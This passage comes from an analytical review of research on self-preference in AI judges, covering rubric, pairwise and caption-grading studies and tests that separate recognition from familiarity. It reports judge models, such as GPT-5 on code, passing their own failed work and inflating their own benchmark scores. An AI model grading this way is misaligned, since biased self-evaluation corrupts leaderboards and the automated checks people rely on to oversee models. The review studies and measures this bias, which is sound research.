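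Suppose a judge favors answers with worked examples and includes them in its own. Half of its opponents' answers also include them. The judge never reverses a verdict, and when both answers have examples or both lack them, it is equally likely to choose either. Its baseline is 0.5. It chooses its own answer every time the opponent's has no examples and half the time otherwise, which is 75% overall, for a score of +0.25. That is slightly higher than DeepSeek-V3.2's score, even though this judge would treat the same text identically if another model had written it. A judge that favors examples but doesn't write them would score −0.25, close to Claude's result.

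A positive score may therefore show only that a judge prefers the style it writes in, and a negative score that it prefers another style. Either preference can distort a leaderboard, but neither proves that the judge favors text because it is its own. To test this, the other 19 judges could compare LongCat's answers with the same opponents' answers. If they chose LongCat's answers nearly as often as LongCat did, a preference shared across judges would be the better explanation.

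### Are more capable judges fairer?

To check that each judge could recognize a clearly better answer, Yang and colleagues gave it 100 pairs of answers that were at least 2.5 points apart. Thirteen judges were right at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favored their own answers by more than 0.08, four disfavored them by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. The average quality of a model's answers didn't predict its bias either. Yang and colleagues call the six that favored their own answers "Machiavellian Judges", which suggests strategy, although the study measured only their choices.

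These results support the finding that capable models are not necessarily fair judges. They give much weaker support to the paper's suggestion that stronger models often have more self-preference, because accuracy among the 13 judges ranged only from 81% to 87%. That is a difference of six pairs, which is too small to rank the judges.

The scoring method also keeps weak judges' scores close to zero, because a judge's vote for itself counts only if the judge repeats it when the order of the answers is swapped. Llama-3.2-3B gave the same verdict in both orders on only about 1% of outside pairs. Its score of −0.001 reflects this extreme position bias, which leaves almost no room for any other result. Mistral-Nemo and Llama-3.1-8B were consistent on about 16% of outside pairs. If they were equally inconsistent about their own answers, their scores could only fall between roughly −0.08 and +0.08.

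GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy figure looks suspect, and a technical fault in one of the tests seems more likely than incompetence. The model chose the better answer in only 52% of the clear-cut pairs, which is close to chance. But a judge that guessed would repeat its verdict about half the time when the order of the answers was swapped, and GLM-4.5-Air did so on about 83% of the nearly equal outside pairs.

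Bias can also change between versions of a model. DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored +0.024 and the later DeepSeek-V3.2 scored +0.226, so a developer who upgrades a judge needs to measure its bias again.

### Rubrics that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues used rubric grading, in which the judge does not choose between its own answer and another. Their ratio compares how often a judge wrongly passes its own failures with how often it wrongly passes those of unrelated models.

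Besides LiveCodeBench and HealthBench, the study used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas".

| Judge | Code: own failures passed | Code: unrelated models' failures passed | Code ratio | IFEval ratio | HealthBench ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
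| Qwen3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 1.15 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.54 | 1.03 | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 30B | 30.4% | 28.1% | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
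| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.30 | 1.12 |

GPT-5 was 97% accurate on code despite its ratio of 20.15, because only about 0.2% of its roughly 68,000 verdicts on all 12 models' programs were cases where it wrongly passed its own. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a strong model catches its own mistakes.

GPT-5's ratio is also high because its denominator, the share of unrelated models' failures that it passed, is only 1.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed the same share of its own failures as GPT-5, 38%, but its ratio is only 1.71 because it also passed 22.3% of unrelated models' failures. If GPT-5 had passed 2.9% of unrelated models' failures, its ratio would have fallen from 20 to 13. The difference between the two rates is less sensitive to such small changes. It is 36 percentage points for GPT-5 and 20 for Llama 4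 Maverick, which comes second. GPT-5 still has the strongest self-preference by this measure, but its difference is less than twice Maverick's, while its ratio is 15 times Maverick's.

A large denominator instead keeps the ratio low. On IFEval, Gemma 3 27B passed 95% of its own failures and 88% of unrelated models' failures. Passing all of its own would have raised its ratio to only 1.14. The weaker judges' low IFEval ratios are therefore little evidence of fairness, since these judges missed most failures regardless of which model wrote the answer. GPT-5's IFEval ratio is uncertain because it is based on 7 wrong passes out of 32 failures, and its 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

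A judge's ratio can rise as the judge becomes more accurate. At its default setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 84% of the IFEval criteria correctly and had a ratio of 0.98. When Pombal and colleagues set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high, its accuracy rose to about 92% and its ratio to between 1.55 and 1.63, though the intervals are wide here too. GPT-5's ratio showed no clear trend with reasoning effort.

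A model with a ratio below 1 can still be an inaccurate judge. Qwen3 235B had the lowest ratio on code, 0.83, and rarely marked a failed test as passed, but its overall accuracy was only 65% because it also rejected many programs that worked.

### Medical answers and points on a leaderboard

On HealthBench, where a majority vote of five models set the reference verdict, five of the 12 judges had ratios below 1. The lowest was 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, which wrongly passed 17% of its own failures and 24% of unrelated models' failures. Maverick was one of the voting models, but excluding its family from the vote only changed the ratio to 0.70. The ratio was still 0.71 when the comparison included only models with answers of similar quality.

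That stricter comparison reversed the direction of the bias for some other judges. Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13, and Qwen3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95. GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38, still clearly above 1. So for judges with ratios near 1, the direction of the bias depends on which models are compared.

Pombal and colleagues also converted the verdicts into benchmark scores out of 100. For each judge, they calculated the difference between its score for each model and the reference score, then subtracted the judge's average difference to correct for leniency. By this measure, Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 points too many and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 too many, and either margin could change the order of a leaderboard.

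Some of those points reflect errors that other judges share. Six other judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by up to 4.9 points, which is about 6 points less than it overrated itself. Nine of the other 11 judges underrated GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 overrated it the most of the 11, by 1.9 points, which is 2.8 points less than GPT-5 overrated itself.

A judge can have a ratio below 1 and still inflate its own score. Llama 4 Scout had a ratio of 0.80 but gave itself 2.6 points too many. Its answers failed more criteria than any other model's, so a fairly low rate of wrong passes still added up to many unearned points.

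Self-preference also depends on the judging format. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues also tested the nine open-weight judges with pairwise comparison and direct scoring. Pairwise comparison produced considerably more self-preference than rubrics, while direct scoring produced about the same amount as rubrics. Pombal and colleagues suggest that comparing answers directly makes it easier for a judge to identify its own. The errors under rubrics were also milder. When a judge overrated its own losing answer, the result was a tie rather than a win in 88% to 98% of cases. Yang and colleagues used pairwise comparison throughout, which may be one reason they found such large effects.

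### Anthropic's tests of its own models

Anthropic has published tests of whether Claude favors work attributed to it. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates test scenarios for a chosen behavior. In a typical scenario for self-preference, a model sees several abstracts for a research paper, is told that it wrote one of them, and has to pick the best. Claude Opus 4.1 writes the scenarios and rates each response from 1 to 10 for self-preference. The result is the share of responses that score 7 or higher.

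The scenarios follow a test in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, and the tool reproduced the card's ranking of four Claude models, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased when Gupta and colleagues varied the number of examples, the conversation length and the amount of reasoning by Opus 4.1, but the order of the other three models changed with Opus's reasoning. One weakness is that Opus, itself a Claude model, judged whether Claude models favor themselves, although its ratings correlated well with human ratings (0.86) on 40 transcripts covering various behaviors.

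More reasoning reduced self-preference in Claude Sonnet 4 because the model more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because its choices became more even. Declining may be the right response to a person asking for advice, but it would leave an automated grading system without a verdict.

*Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a test in which newer Claude models rate a transcript after learning that Claude wrote it. This information raised the ratings from Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by less than 0.2 points out of 10. Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favoritism, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

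These small effects are compatible with the large ones on code because the tests differ. Anthropic's tests measure how a model reacts to a claim about authorship, while Pombal and colleagues gave judges no such claim. A model that ignores those claims can still overlook a bug in its own program. Some of the newest models also appear to favor their own answers when authorship is hidden. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra each ranked their own answers higher than the other judges ranked them.

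Anthropic also used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check Claude's grading of political even-handedness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, both models graded a sample of 250 prompts, and they disagreed most about Llama 4, not about a Claude model.

### Judges that look at images

Self-preference also appears in models that judge text about images. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models each caption 4,500 photographs in one sentence, then score all 54,000 captions. Each model scored every caption twice, once with human-written captions for comparison and once without, which produced about 1.3 million scores.

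The analysis first adjusts for how strict each judge is and how widely its scores vary. For each caption-writing model, it then calculates how many standard deviations the model's score for itself lies above the average from all 12 judges. All 12 models had positive results, with and without the human captions. With them, the results ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. GPT-4o's result was 0.55, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 2.64.

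The consistent direction of these results is more informative than their size. With 12 judges, the highest possible value is about 3.3, which a model reaches whenever the other 11 agree exactly and it scores itself higher, whether by one point or thirty. Disagreement among the other judges can also hide a bias. One judge, LLaVA-1.5, gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B an unusually low score, and without that judge Qwen's result nearly doubled to 0.93. With human captions, the result was higher for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.64, against 1.84 without them) and lower for GPT-4o (0.55, against 1.08).

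### Does a judge repeat its own misreading?

One caption in the study by Koyama and colleagues shows how a judge could overrate its own work without favoritism. Gemini 2.5 Pro described some wood in a photograph as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges gave the caption a below-average score, but Gemini gave it 1 out of 1, above its average of 0.76 for its own captions. It may well have mistaken the wood for beehives again when grading, which would have made the caption look accurate.

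The results on rubrics suggest that judges also repeat their own misreadings when they evaluate code. To judge whether a program will pass a test, a model must work out what the problem requires, as it did when it wrote the program, whereas it can check an answer for commas without understanding the question. If repeated misreadings cause much of the bias, the gap between how a judge treats its own failures and how it treats those of unrelated models should be widest on code. For GPT-5, the gap was 36 percentage points on code, 7 on IFEval and 3 on HealthBench. Code also produced the widest gap for six other judges, including both Claude models. Qwen3 235B was an exception, with a gap of 18 points on IFEval and none in its own favor on code.

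Judges from different developers also make some of the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that all 12 models' programs had failed, so any "pass" verdict was wrong. Five judges from different model families agreed with one another somewhat more than chance would predict, scoring 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the equivalent IFEval criteria, they scored 0.31.

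This evidence doesn't show how much of GPT-5's gap comes from repeated misreadings. Researchers could test this by copying the bug from one of GPT-5's failed programs into another model's program and asking GPT-5 to grade both. If GPT-5 passed both equally often, the misunderstanding would explain its verdict. If it passed its own more often, something about the authorship or style would have to explain the difference.

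## Does a judge favor its own text because it recognizes it or because it finds it familiar?

Better answers, hard questions and repeated misreadings account for much of the favoritism that researchers have measured, but some appears to remain. This remaining favoritism has two main explanations. The recognition explanation is that a judge detects that it wrote a text and rates the text higher for that reason. The familiarity explanation is that a judge overrates any text it can easily predict, whoever wrote it, and its own text is usually easy to predict.

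The two explanations lead to different expectations when another model writes an answer that the judge finds very predictable. If familiarity causes the bias, the judge will overrate that answer too, but if recognition causes it, the judge will do so only when it mistakes the answer for its own. Removing clues to the author would help reduce a bias caused by recognition, but a judge that favors predictable text would still do so.

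### Training models to recognize their summaries

Panickssery and colleagues made the first detailed case that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, both of which include human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model summarized the same articles, in one sentence for XSUM and in three or four short highlights for CNN/DailyMail. Each model then saw its own summary next to one by another model or a person. In separate runs, it chose the better summary and guessed which one it had written.

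GPT-4 picked out its own summary with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all found human summaries the easiest to tell from their own, and Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the other two models. GPT-4 had as much trouble telling its summaries from Llama 2's as from GPT-3.5's, even though Llama 2 is a much weaker model from another company.

When shown a single summary, GPT-4 almost never identified it as its own, while GPT-3.5 almost always did. GPT-3.5's average confidence that it had written a summary was 0.88 for its own summaries and 0.89 for GPT-4's. Recognition is therefore a weak explanation for any bias these models show in direct scoring, where the judge sees one text at a time.

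In the main experiment, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, giving them extra training on the narrow task of identifying their own summary by its number. They used 500 of the articles for training and the other 500 for testing. Both models reached more than 90% accuracy, and training on one dataset improved recognition on the other. Across the models, self-preference changed roughly linearly with recognition.

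The two answers were also related within individual pairs. For GPT-3.5 on XSUM, the rank correlation between its confidence that it wrote a summary and its confidence that the summary was better rose from 0.41 before fine-tuning to 0.74 after fine-tuning on XSUM.

Fine-tuning of any kind might have had this effect, so the team trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. They trained one more copy to always answer "1" and another to answer at random. These models showed the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference, so the team found no sign that any of these properties changed self-preference independently of recognition.

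Panickssery and colleagues also considered reverse causation, the possibility that fine-tuning had improved a model's summaries and the model recognized them by their quality. But judges gave the fine-tuned models' summaries an average preference of only 0.46 over the original models' summaries, so the summaries had not improved.

### Other explanations for the straight line

Panickssery and colleagues call their results initial evidence that recognition causes self-preference, and say that a full test would need tools for tracing causes inside a model. They also did not control for the quality of the summaries. This may matter a lot, since the effect on these summaries became negative in the later proxy test by Roytburg and colleagues.

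The linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference could also come from the training format. For both the recognition and quality questions, the model sees the same two summaries and answers "1" or "2". A model that has learned to answer with the number of its own summary may keep doing so when asked which summary is better. The control tasks don't rule this out, because a model that has learned to pick the longer summary might do so for both questions, and its two scores would still move together. The case that recognition causes the preference would be more convincing if the fine-tuned models also gave their own summaries higher numerical grades.

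Causation could also run the other way within a pair. A model that can't tell which summary it wrote may name the one it thinks is better. Davidson and colleagues found this pattern with a different set of prompts, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), with models choosing the answer they considered best, whatever its origin. Llama 2's results fit this pattern, because before fine-tuning it could tell its summaries only from human ones, yet its answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.73 on XSUM, much higher than GPT-3.5's. The check for reverse causation doesn't address this, because it tests whether the summaries improved, not how a model decides which one is its own.

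### Can newer models recognize their own text?

Recognition can explain self-preference only in models that can recognize their own text. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Nina Panickssery (2024) tested a small Llama 3 chat model on about 1,000 texts from each of four datasets. (Arjun Panickssery led the summarization study.) In paired tests, the model could tell its own text from human text in all four datasets and from other models' text in three.

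Much of this success came from length, because Llama 3 often wrote more than the other models. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all the texts to the same length, Llama 3 lost most or all of its ability to tell its own text from that of other chat models. It could still tell its text from human writing, but the base version of Llama 3, which had no chat training, could not. Most judges compare one model's answer with another's, and Llama 3 was weakest at recognizing its own text in that kind of comparison.

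Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found that ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, were mostly unable to recognize their own text. Each model wrote 100 short texts of about 100 words and 100 longer ones of about 500. Each model then classified all 1,000 texts in each set as its own or not. A model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time, but the average accuracy was 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones.

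When the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten names, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as random guessing. Only four ever named themselves as the author of a long text. GPT and Claude models wrote 40% of the long texts but were named as the author in 97.7% of the answers.

A model could recognize its own style well and still fail such a test, so these failures may reflect how models treat their names more than how well they recognize their writing. In one case, GPT-5 rejected its own name because, according to its reasoning, GPT-5 had not been released yet. In another, it leaned toward "no" on the grounds that claiming authorship without certainty was unwise.

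*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, supports this interpretation. In it, 34 models from 11 companies wrote stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Five recent models then named the author of each text without a list of candidates.

| Model naming the author | Right company: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Right company: other texts | Right exact model: all texts |
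|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The strongest models recognized each large company's writing almost perfectly. They cited clues such as Claude's spaces around dashes and quiet endings, and GPT's hedged claims and missing Oxford commas. But they usually mistook the exact model for an older one from the same company. Opus 5.5 identified the exact model for about half of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, and for none from the 24 models released in 2026.

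A current Claude model can recognize Claude's writing, but there is little sign that it can tell its own writing from that of other recent Claude models. If recognition causes favoritism, such a judge should favor recent models from the same company about as much as itself. The ability varies widely between models, and GPT-6.1 Sol's results are too weak for us to assume that every strong judge has it. Desai and colleagues told the models to look for the author, so the results don't show whether a judge does this while grading without being told to.

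A judge may still recognize its own text when the author's name is hidden. Ansari and colleagues describe the bias in their medical study as an affinity for a model's own output, not recognition. They reason that the judges did not know who wrote the answers, but a judge like Opus 5.5 could have worked out from the text which company's model wrote an answer.

### Is recognition just familiarity?

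A model might recognize its own text by how predictable it is, in which case the two explanations would be largely the same. In Llama 3, they seem to be separate. Ackerman and Panickssery found that the model's own texts had much lower perplexity than human texts, but the correlations between perplexity and its claims of authorship were 0.16 at most and often in the wrong direction. The model would usually have identified its own text more accurately by choosing whichever text had the lower perplexity.

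Ackerman and Panickssery also found a signal inside Llama 3 that affects whether it claims to have written a text. As the model reads, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. The team compared these numbers for texts that the model correctly claimed and texts that it correctly denied writing, and called the average difference a "direction". Adding this direction to the model's internal state while it answered could make it claim every test text, including those by people, and subtracting it could make the model deny them all. Adding the direction only while the model read a text also changed its claims.

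The direction had little effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task unless the team subtracted it at high strength, so it was not simply making the model say yes. These experiments show that an internal signal controls what Llama 3 says about authorship, but not that the signal affects its ratings of quality.

Famous texts offer another way to separate recognition from predictability. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) tested the larger Llama 3.1 70B on one-sentence summaries, about 30 of each kind. The model put the probability that it had written its own summaries at 0.85 to 0.88. For memorized texts such as the Declaration of Independence, it put the probability of having written them close to zero, although it could predict them very easily.

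Predictability still played some part. When G. had the model write summaries in different roles, it later labeled as its own 89% of those it had written as a librarian but only 5% of those it had written as a pirate. Across 22 roles, the model was less likely to label a summary as its own if the text was much harder for it to predict without the role than with it (a correlation of −0.81).

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) suggest that models' reactions to their own text differ from their reports about who wrote it. They measured how certain five chat models were about the next word while reading responses by all five. Each model was most certain when reading its own responses. In a wider comparison, this effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and strongest in those with about 70 billion.

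The researchers then tested explicit reports. They inserted the opening words of Llama 3.1 70B's response and asked the model whether someone had done so. They could reverse its answer by changing its internal record of the user's request. The part of this change related to surprise and uncertainty had no effect, and the rest had the full effect on its own.

If the same is true of judges, asking a judge "Did you write this?" may not reveal whether authorship affects its grade. But this experiment covered only a few topics in one model, and spotting words inserted into a conversation is a different task from identifying the author of a finished text.

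### Do judges overrate predictable text?

The main evidence for familiarity comes from Wataoka and colleagues. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Eight models judged the same pairs of answers. For each judge, the bias score compares how often it agreed with people in two situations:

bias = agreement when people preferred the judge's answer − agreement when people preferred the other answer

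GPT-4 had the highest bias score, 0.52. It agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs in which they preferred its answer, but on only 42.5% of those in which they preferred the other one, where it chose its own answer in 160 of 278 pairs. Some of these pairs were probably close calls, so the score may reflect the difficulty of judging them as well as favoritism.

To test familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues measured each answer's perplexity for the judge, which is lower when the text is more predictable to it. They grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, then compared the judge's choices with people's choices in each group. They needed this comparison because predictable text can also be better text. If the judge only shared the human preference for clear writing, its choices would change with perplexity in the same way as people's.

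Four of the six judges in this test (Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B and a 12-billion-parameter Open Assistant model) were influenced more by perplexity than people were. Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. At similar differences in perplexity, these four judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose answers by others. On average, each judge's own answers were also more predictable to it. They concluded that self-preference may be just a preference for familiar text.

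The biggest gap in this evidence is that it leaves out GPT-4, the judge with by far the strongest bias. The developer of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity, so neither model could be tested. The Open Assistant model's results are also hard to reconcile with the conclusion. It overrated predictable text, and its own answers were predictable to it, yet its bias score was slightly negative. Newer Llama models also favored low-perplexity text more than people did, but they had written none of the answers, so their results don't measure self-preference.

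Judges may favor low-perplexity answers because of another trait, such as length. Long answers often have lower perplexity per word, because earlier text helps a model predict the rest, and judges tend to score them higher. The experiment did not vary perplexity while holding everything else constant. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 instead gives higher scores to answers that follow its own style rules, as with the disclaimer before its list of blue items.

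### Testing both explanations on the same judges

Pombal and colleagues examined both explanations in nine open-weight judges. They divided the outputs each judge graded into four groups by perplexity. If familiarity explained self-preference, a judge should wrongly pass its own failures about as often as other models' failures of similar perplexity, so the ratio of the two rates should be close to 1.

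Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was 0.94 on IFEval's checkable instructions, 1.03 on HealthBench and 1.48 on code. Familiarity may therefore fully explain the small effects on the first two benchmarks, but some self-preference remained on code, though the 95% interval there is wide, from 1.10 to 2.61. The results for less predictable outputs are too uncertain to be useful, probably because few of the judges' own outputs fall into those groups.

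The researchers also showed each judge its own outputs, asked whether it had written them, and calculated separate ratios for those it identified as its own and those it did not.

| Benchmark | Ratio for outputs the judge claimed | Ratio for outputs it did not claim |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |

The large difference on code supports the recognition explanation, but a judge may claim to have written the programs that look correct to it. If a faulty program looked correct, the judge would then both claim it and pass it, even if recognition had no effect on the verdict. The figures also combine nine judges, so a judge that claims most programs and is biased for some other reason could raise the ratio in the first column.

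### What happens when researchers reword the answers?

Changing the text tests this more directly than sorting it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) did this with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 4,200 words. Five models each chose an answer and gave a short reason, then judged their own answers against those of the other models. The study focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right. There, judges tended to prefer the answers they also identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63.

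Mahbub and Feng then had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. All five judges became less likely to choose their own wrong answers, and recognition fell overall. The swaps did not seem to make the answers worse. Thirty human raters found no difference in quality across 500 examples, and the same swaps had much less effect when a judge compared answers by two other models. Four more judges showed the same pattern:

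| Judge | Chooses the right answer when its own is wrong: before | After | Identifies its own answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to reduced recognition. The table gives some reason to doubt this, because Mistral Small improved the most, by 6.7 points, even though it had rarely identified its own answers to begin with. The comparison is rough because the recognition figures also include pairs in which the judge's answer was right.

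A similar mismatch appeared when the researchers had a model rewrite programs in a different style without changing their behavior. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy against GPT-3.5 rose from 23% to 55% on programs where Llama's own solution was wrong, while its recognition rate stayed at about 14%. These percentages are based on only about 22 programs.

Familiarity could explain the effect of the synonyms equally well. A synonym chosen by another model will usually be less predictable to the judge than the word it replaces, so the swap makes the answer harder to recognize and less familiar. The swap would also affect other judges less, because the original words were less predictable to them.

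In the next experiment, each judge paraphrased its rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The judges then chose their own wrong answers more often and became better at identifying which answer was theirs. Both explanations predict less self-preference here, because paraphrasing should have made the author harder to identify and the rival's answer more familiar.

Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that, with no difference in style to go on, a judge chose the answer it agreed with, both as the better one and as its own. This is plausible for a multiple-choice question, where a judge that has misread the passage once may do so again. It also means a recognition test can partly measure agreement, which weakens the correlation of 0.63 as evidence that recognition causes the preference. Paraphrasing may also have removed useful details from the rival's answer, since the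 human quality check focused on the synonyms.

To compare the effects of style and belief, Mahbub and Feng had each judge write a reason for its rival's correct choice, while the rival wrote one for the judge's wrong choice. The three stronger judges, DeepSeek-V3 and two Llama 4 models, now tended to prefer the correct choice, which came with their own reasoning. The rival's reasoning made the wrong choice more attractive to the two weaker judges. Mahbub and Feng conclude that strong models favor their own writing even when it contradicts their earlier choice. But the study did not control for persuasiveness, and a strong model may write more convincing reasons, especially for a correct answer.

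### How could an experiment separate the causes?

Style is the main obstacle to separating recognition from familiarity, because the same habits of wording make a text both recognizable and predictable. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference among models for their own text, and it describes the self-preference in earlier studies as small, uneven and largely due to style, which fits both explanations. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measures how judges' preference for their own model families changes once the analysis adjusts for how likely each judge found the text. Even a large drop would not show that familiarity is the cause, because a judge may also recognize the text it finds likely.

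*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* describes an experiment that removed style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, repeated the task 30 times, and then graded all the selections without being told which model had made them. The selections were distinctive enough for a simple program to identify the right model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Self-preference was close to zero (0.003 points on a seven-point scale) after adjusting for selection quality and judge strictness and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same grades.

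The paper treats this as evidence against familiarity, because a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But the researchers did not measure how predictable the selections were to each judge. The paper also acknowledges that the judges may have been unable to recognize their own selections. The experiment removed the wording that both explanations depend on, so it can't distinguish between them. It does suggest that a distinctive taste in content is not always enough to produce self-preference.

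A better experiment would change one cause at a time. To test recognition, researchers could give a judge two equally good answers by other models and add Ackerman and Panickssery's authorship direction to its activations while it reads one of them. The text would stay the same, but the judge would be more likely to treat it as its own. If the judge then rated that answer higher, recognition would be a cause of the preference. The researchers would also need to repeat the test with a random direction of the same strength, in case any disturbance raises the rating, and check that the authorship direction had not made the text more predictable to the judge.

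To test familiarity, researchers could train the judge to predict another model's writing, without identifying the author, until it predicted that writing as well as its own. If the judge then began to overrate new answers by that model while still classifying them as not its own, familiarity would be enough to cause the bias. In both tests, the two answers would have to reach the same conclusion, so that agreement with one conclusion could not explain the judge's preference.

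## What changes when the judge is shown who wrote the text?

The simplest way to test whether authorship affects a judge is to keep the work the same and change only what the judge learns about its author. Some researchers add an explicit label, such as "your own selection". Others place the work in the conversation as though the judge had produced it in an earlier turn. Explicit labels have had effects ranging from large to negligible. Placing the work in an earlier turn can make a model much worse at catching its own mistakes.

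### Blind ratings of story ideas

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose sets of prewritten story elements. The same models then rated the sets, with and without labels, from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, "tellability" (whether the story would have a point worth telling) and "dimensionality" (whether the elements depend on one another).

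Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets a higher average score than other models' sets. The gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6, 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.7. Grok 4.3 and the smaller of two Qwen models scored their own sets 0.67 and 0.90 points lower. But nearly every judge gave Kimi's sets high scores, so the high scores Kimi gave them are weak evidence of favoritism.

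To separate favoritism from quality, Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model that treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + the judge's leniency + the selecting model's quality + the individual set's quality + a bonus if the set is the judge's own

The bonus, which measures self-preference, was 0.181 points across all ten judges but almost zero without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. On every quality, those two judges had given at least 81% of their ratings to two neighboring scores.

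A judge that gives every set the same score can appear to favor its own. Suppose a judge gives every set 5.5, while the other judges rate the sets it wrote a point below average. The statistical model predicts that the judge will give its own sets 4.5, so it counts the extra point as a bonus. Leaving such judges out is therefore reasonable.

The average was near zero, but some judges may have overrated their own sets while others underrated theirs. When the researchers included all ten judges and let the bonus differ between them, its standard deviation was 0.41 points.

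### The same ideas with a label

For the second experiment, Chae and colleagues found 40 pairs of sets for each judge. Each pair had one set by the judge and one by another model, with nearly equal scores from that judge in the blind test. The judge then rated the sets one at a time. The prompt described each set as "your own selection" in some runs and as the work of "another language model" in others, whoever had really chosen it. The average scores were:

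| Who chose the set | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by about 0.43 points, and the effect was almost the same for true and false labels. The effect ranged from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for dimensionality. The true author made almost no difference, partly because the researchers had matched the sets using the judge's own blind scores. Any favoritism in those scores had already influenced which sets counted as equal.

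All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with its blind ratings, Claude Opus 4.7 added 0.28 points to sets labeled as its own and left its scores for sets labeled as another model's almost unchanged. GPT-5.5 took 0.34 points off sets labeled as another model's and barely changed its scores for those labeled as its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro and five other judges raised their scores for sets labeled as their own and lowered them for sets labeled as another model's.

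The difference between the two labels is more certain than this division into bonuses and penalties, because the labeled prompt also told the judge that the set had been chosen as the most useful for writing a story, which the blind prompt did not mention. The label "another language model" also rules out a human author, so the penalty could come from a judge marking down machine-written work in general rather than the work of its rivals. The experiment had no "human" label to distinguish these explanations.

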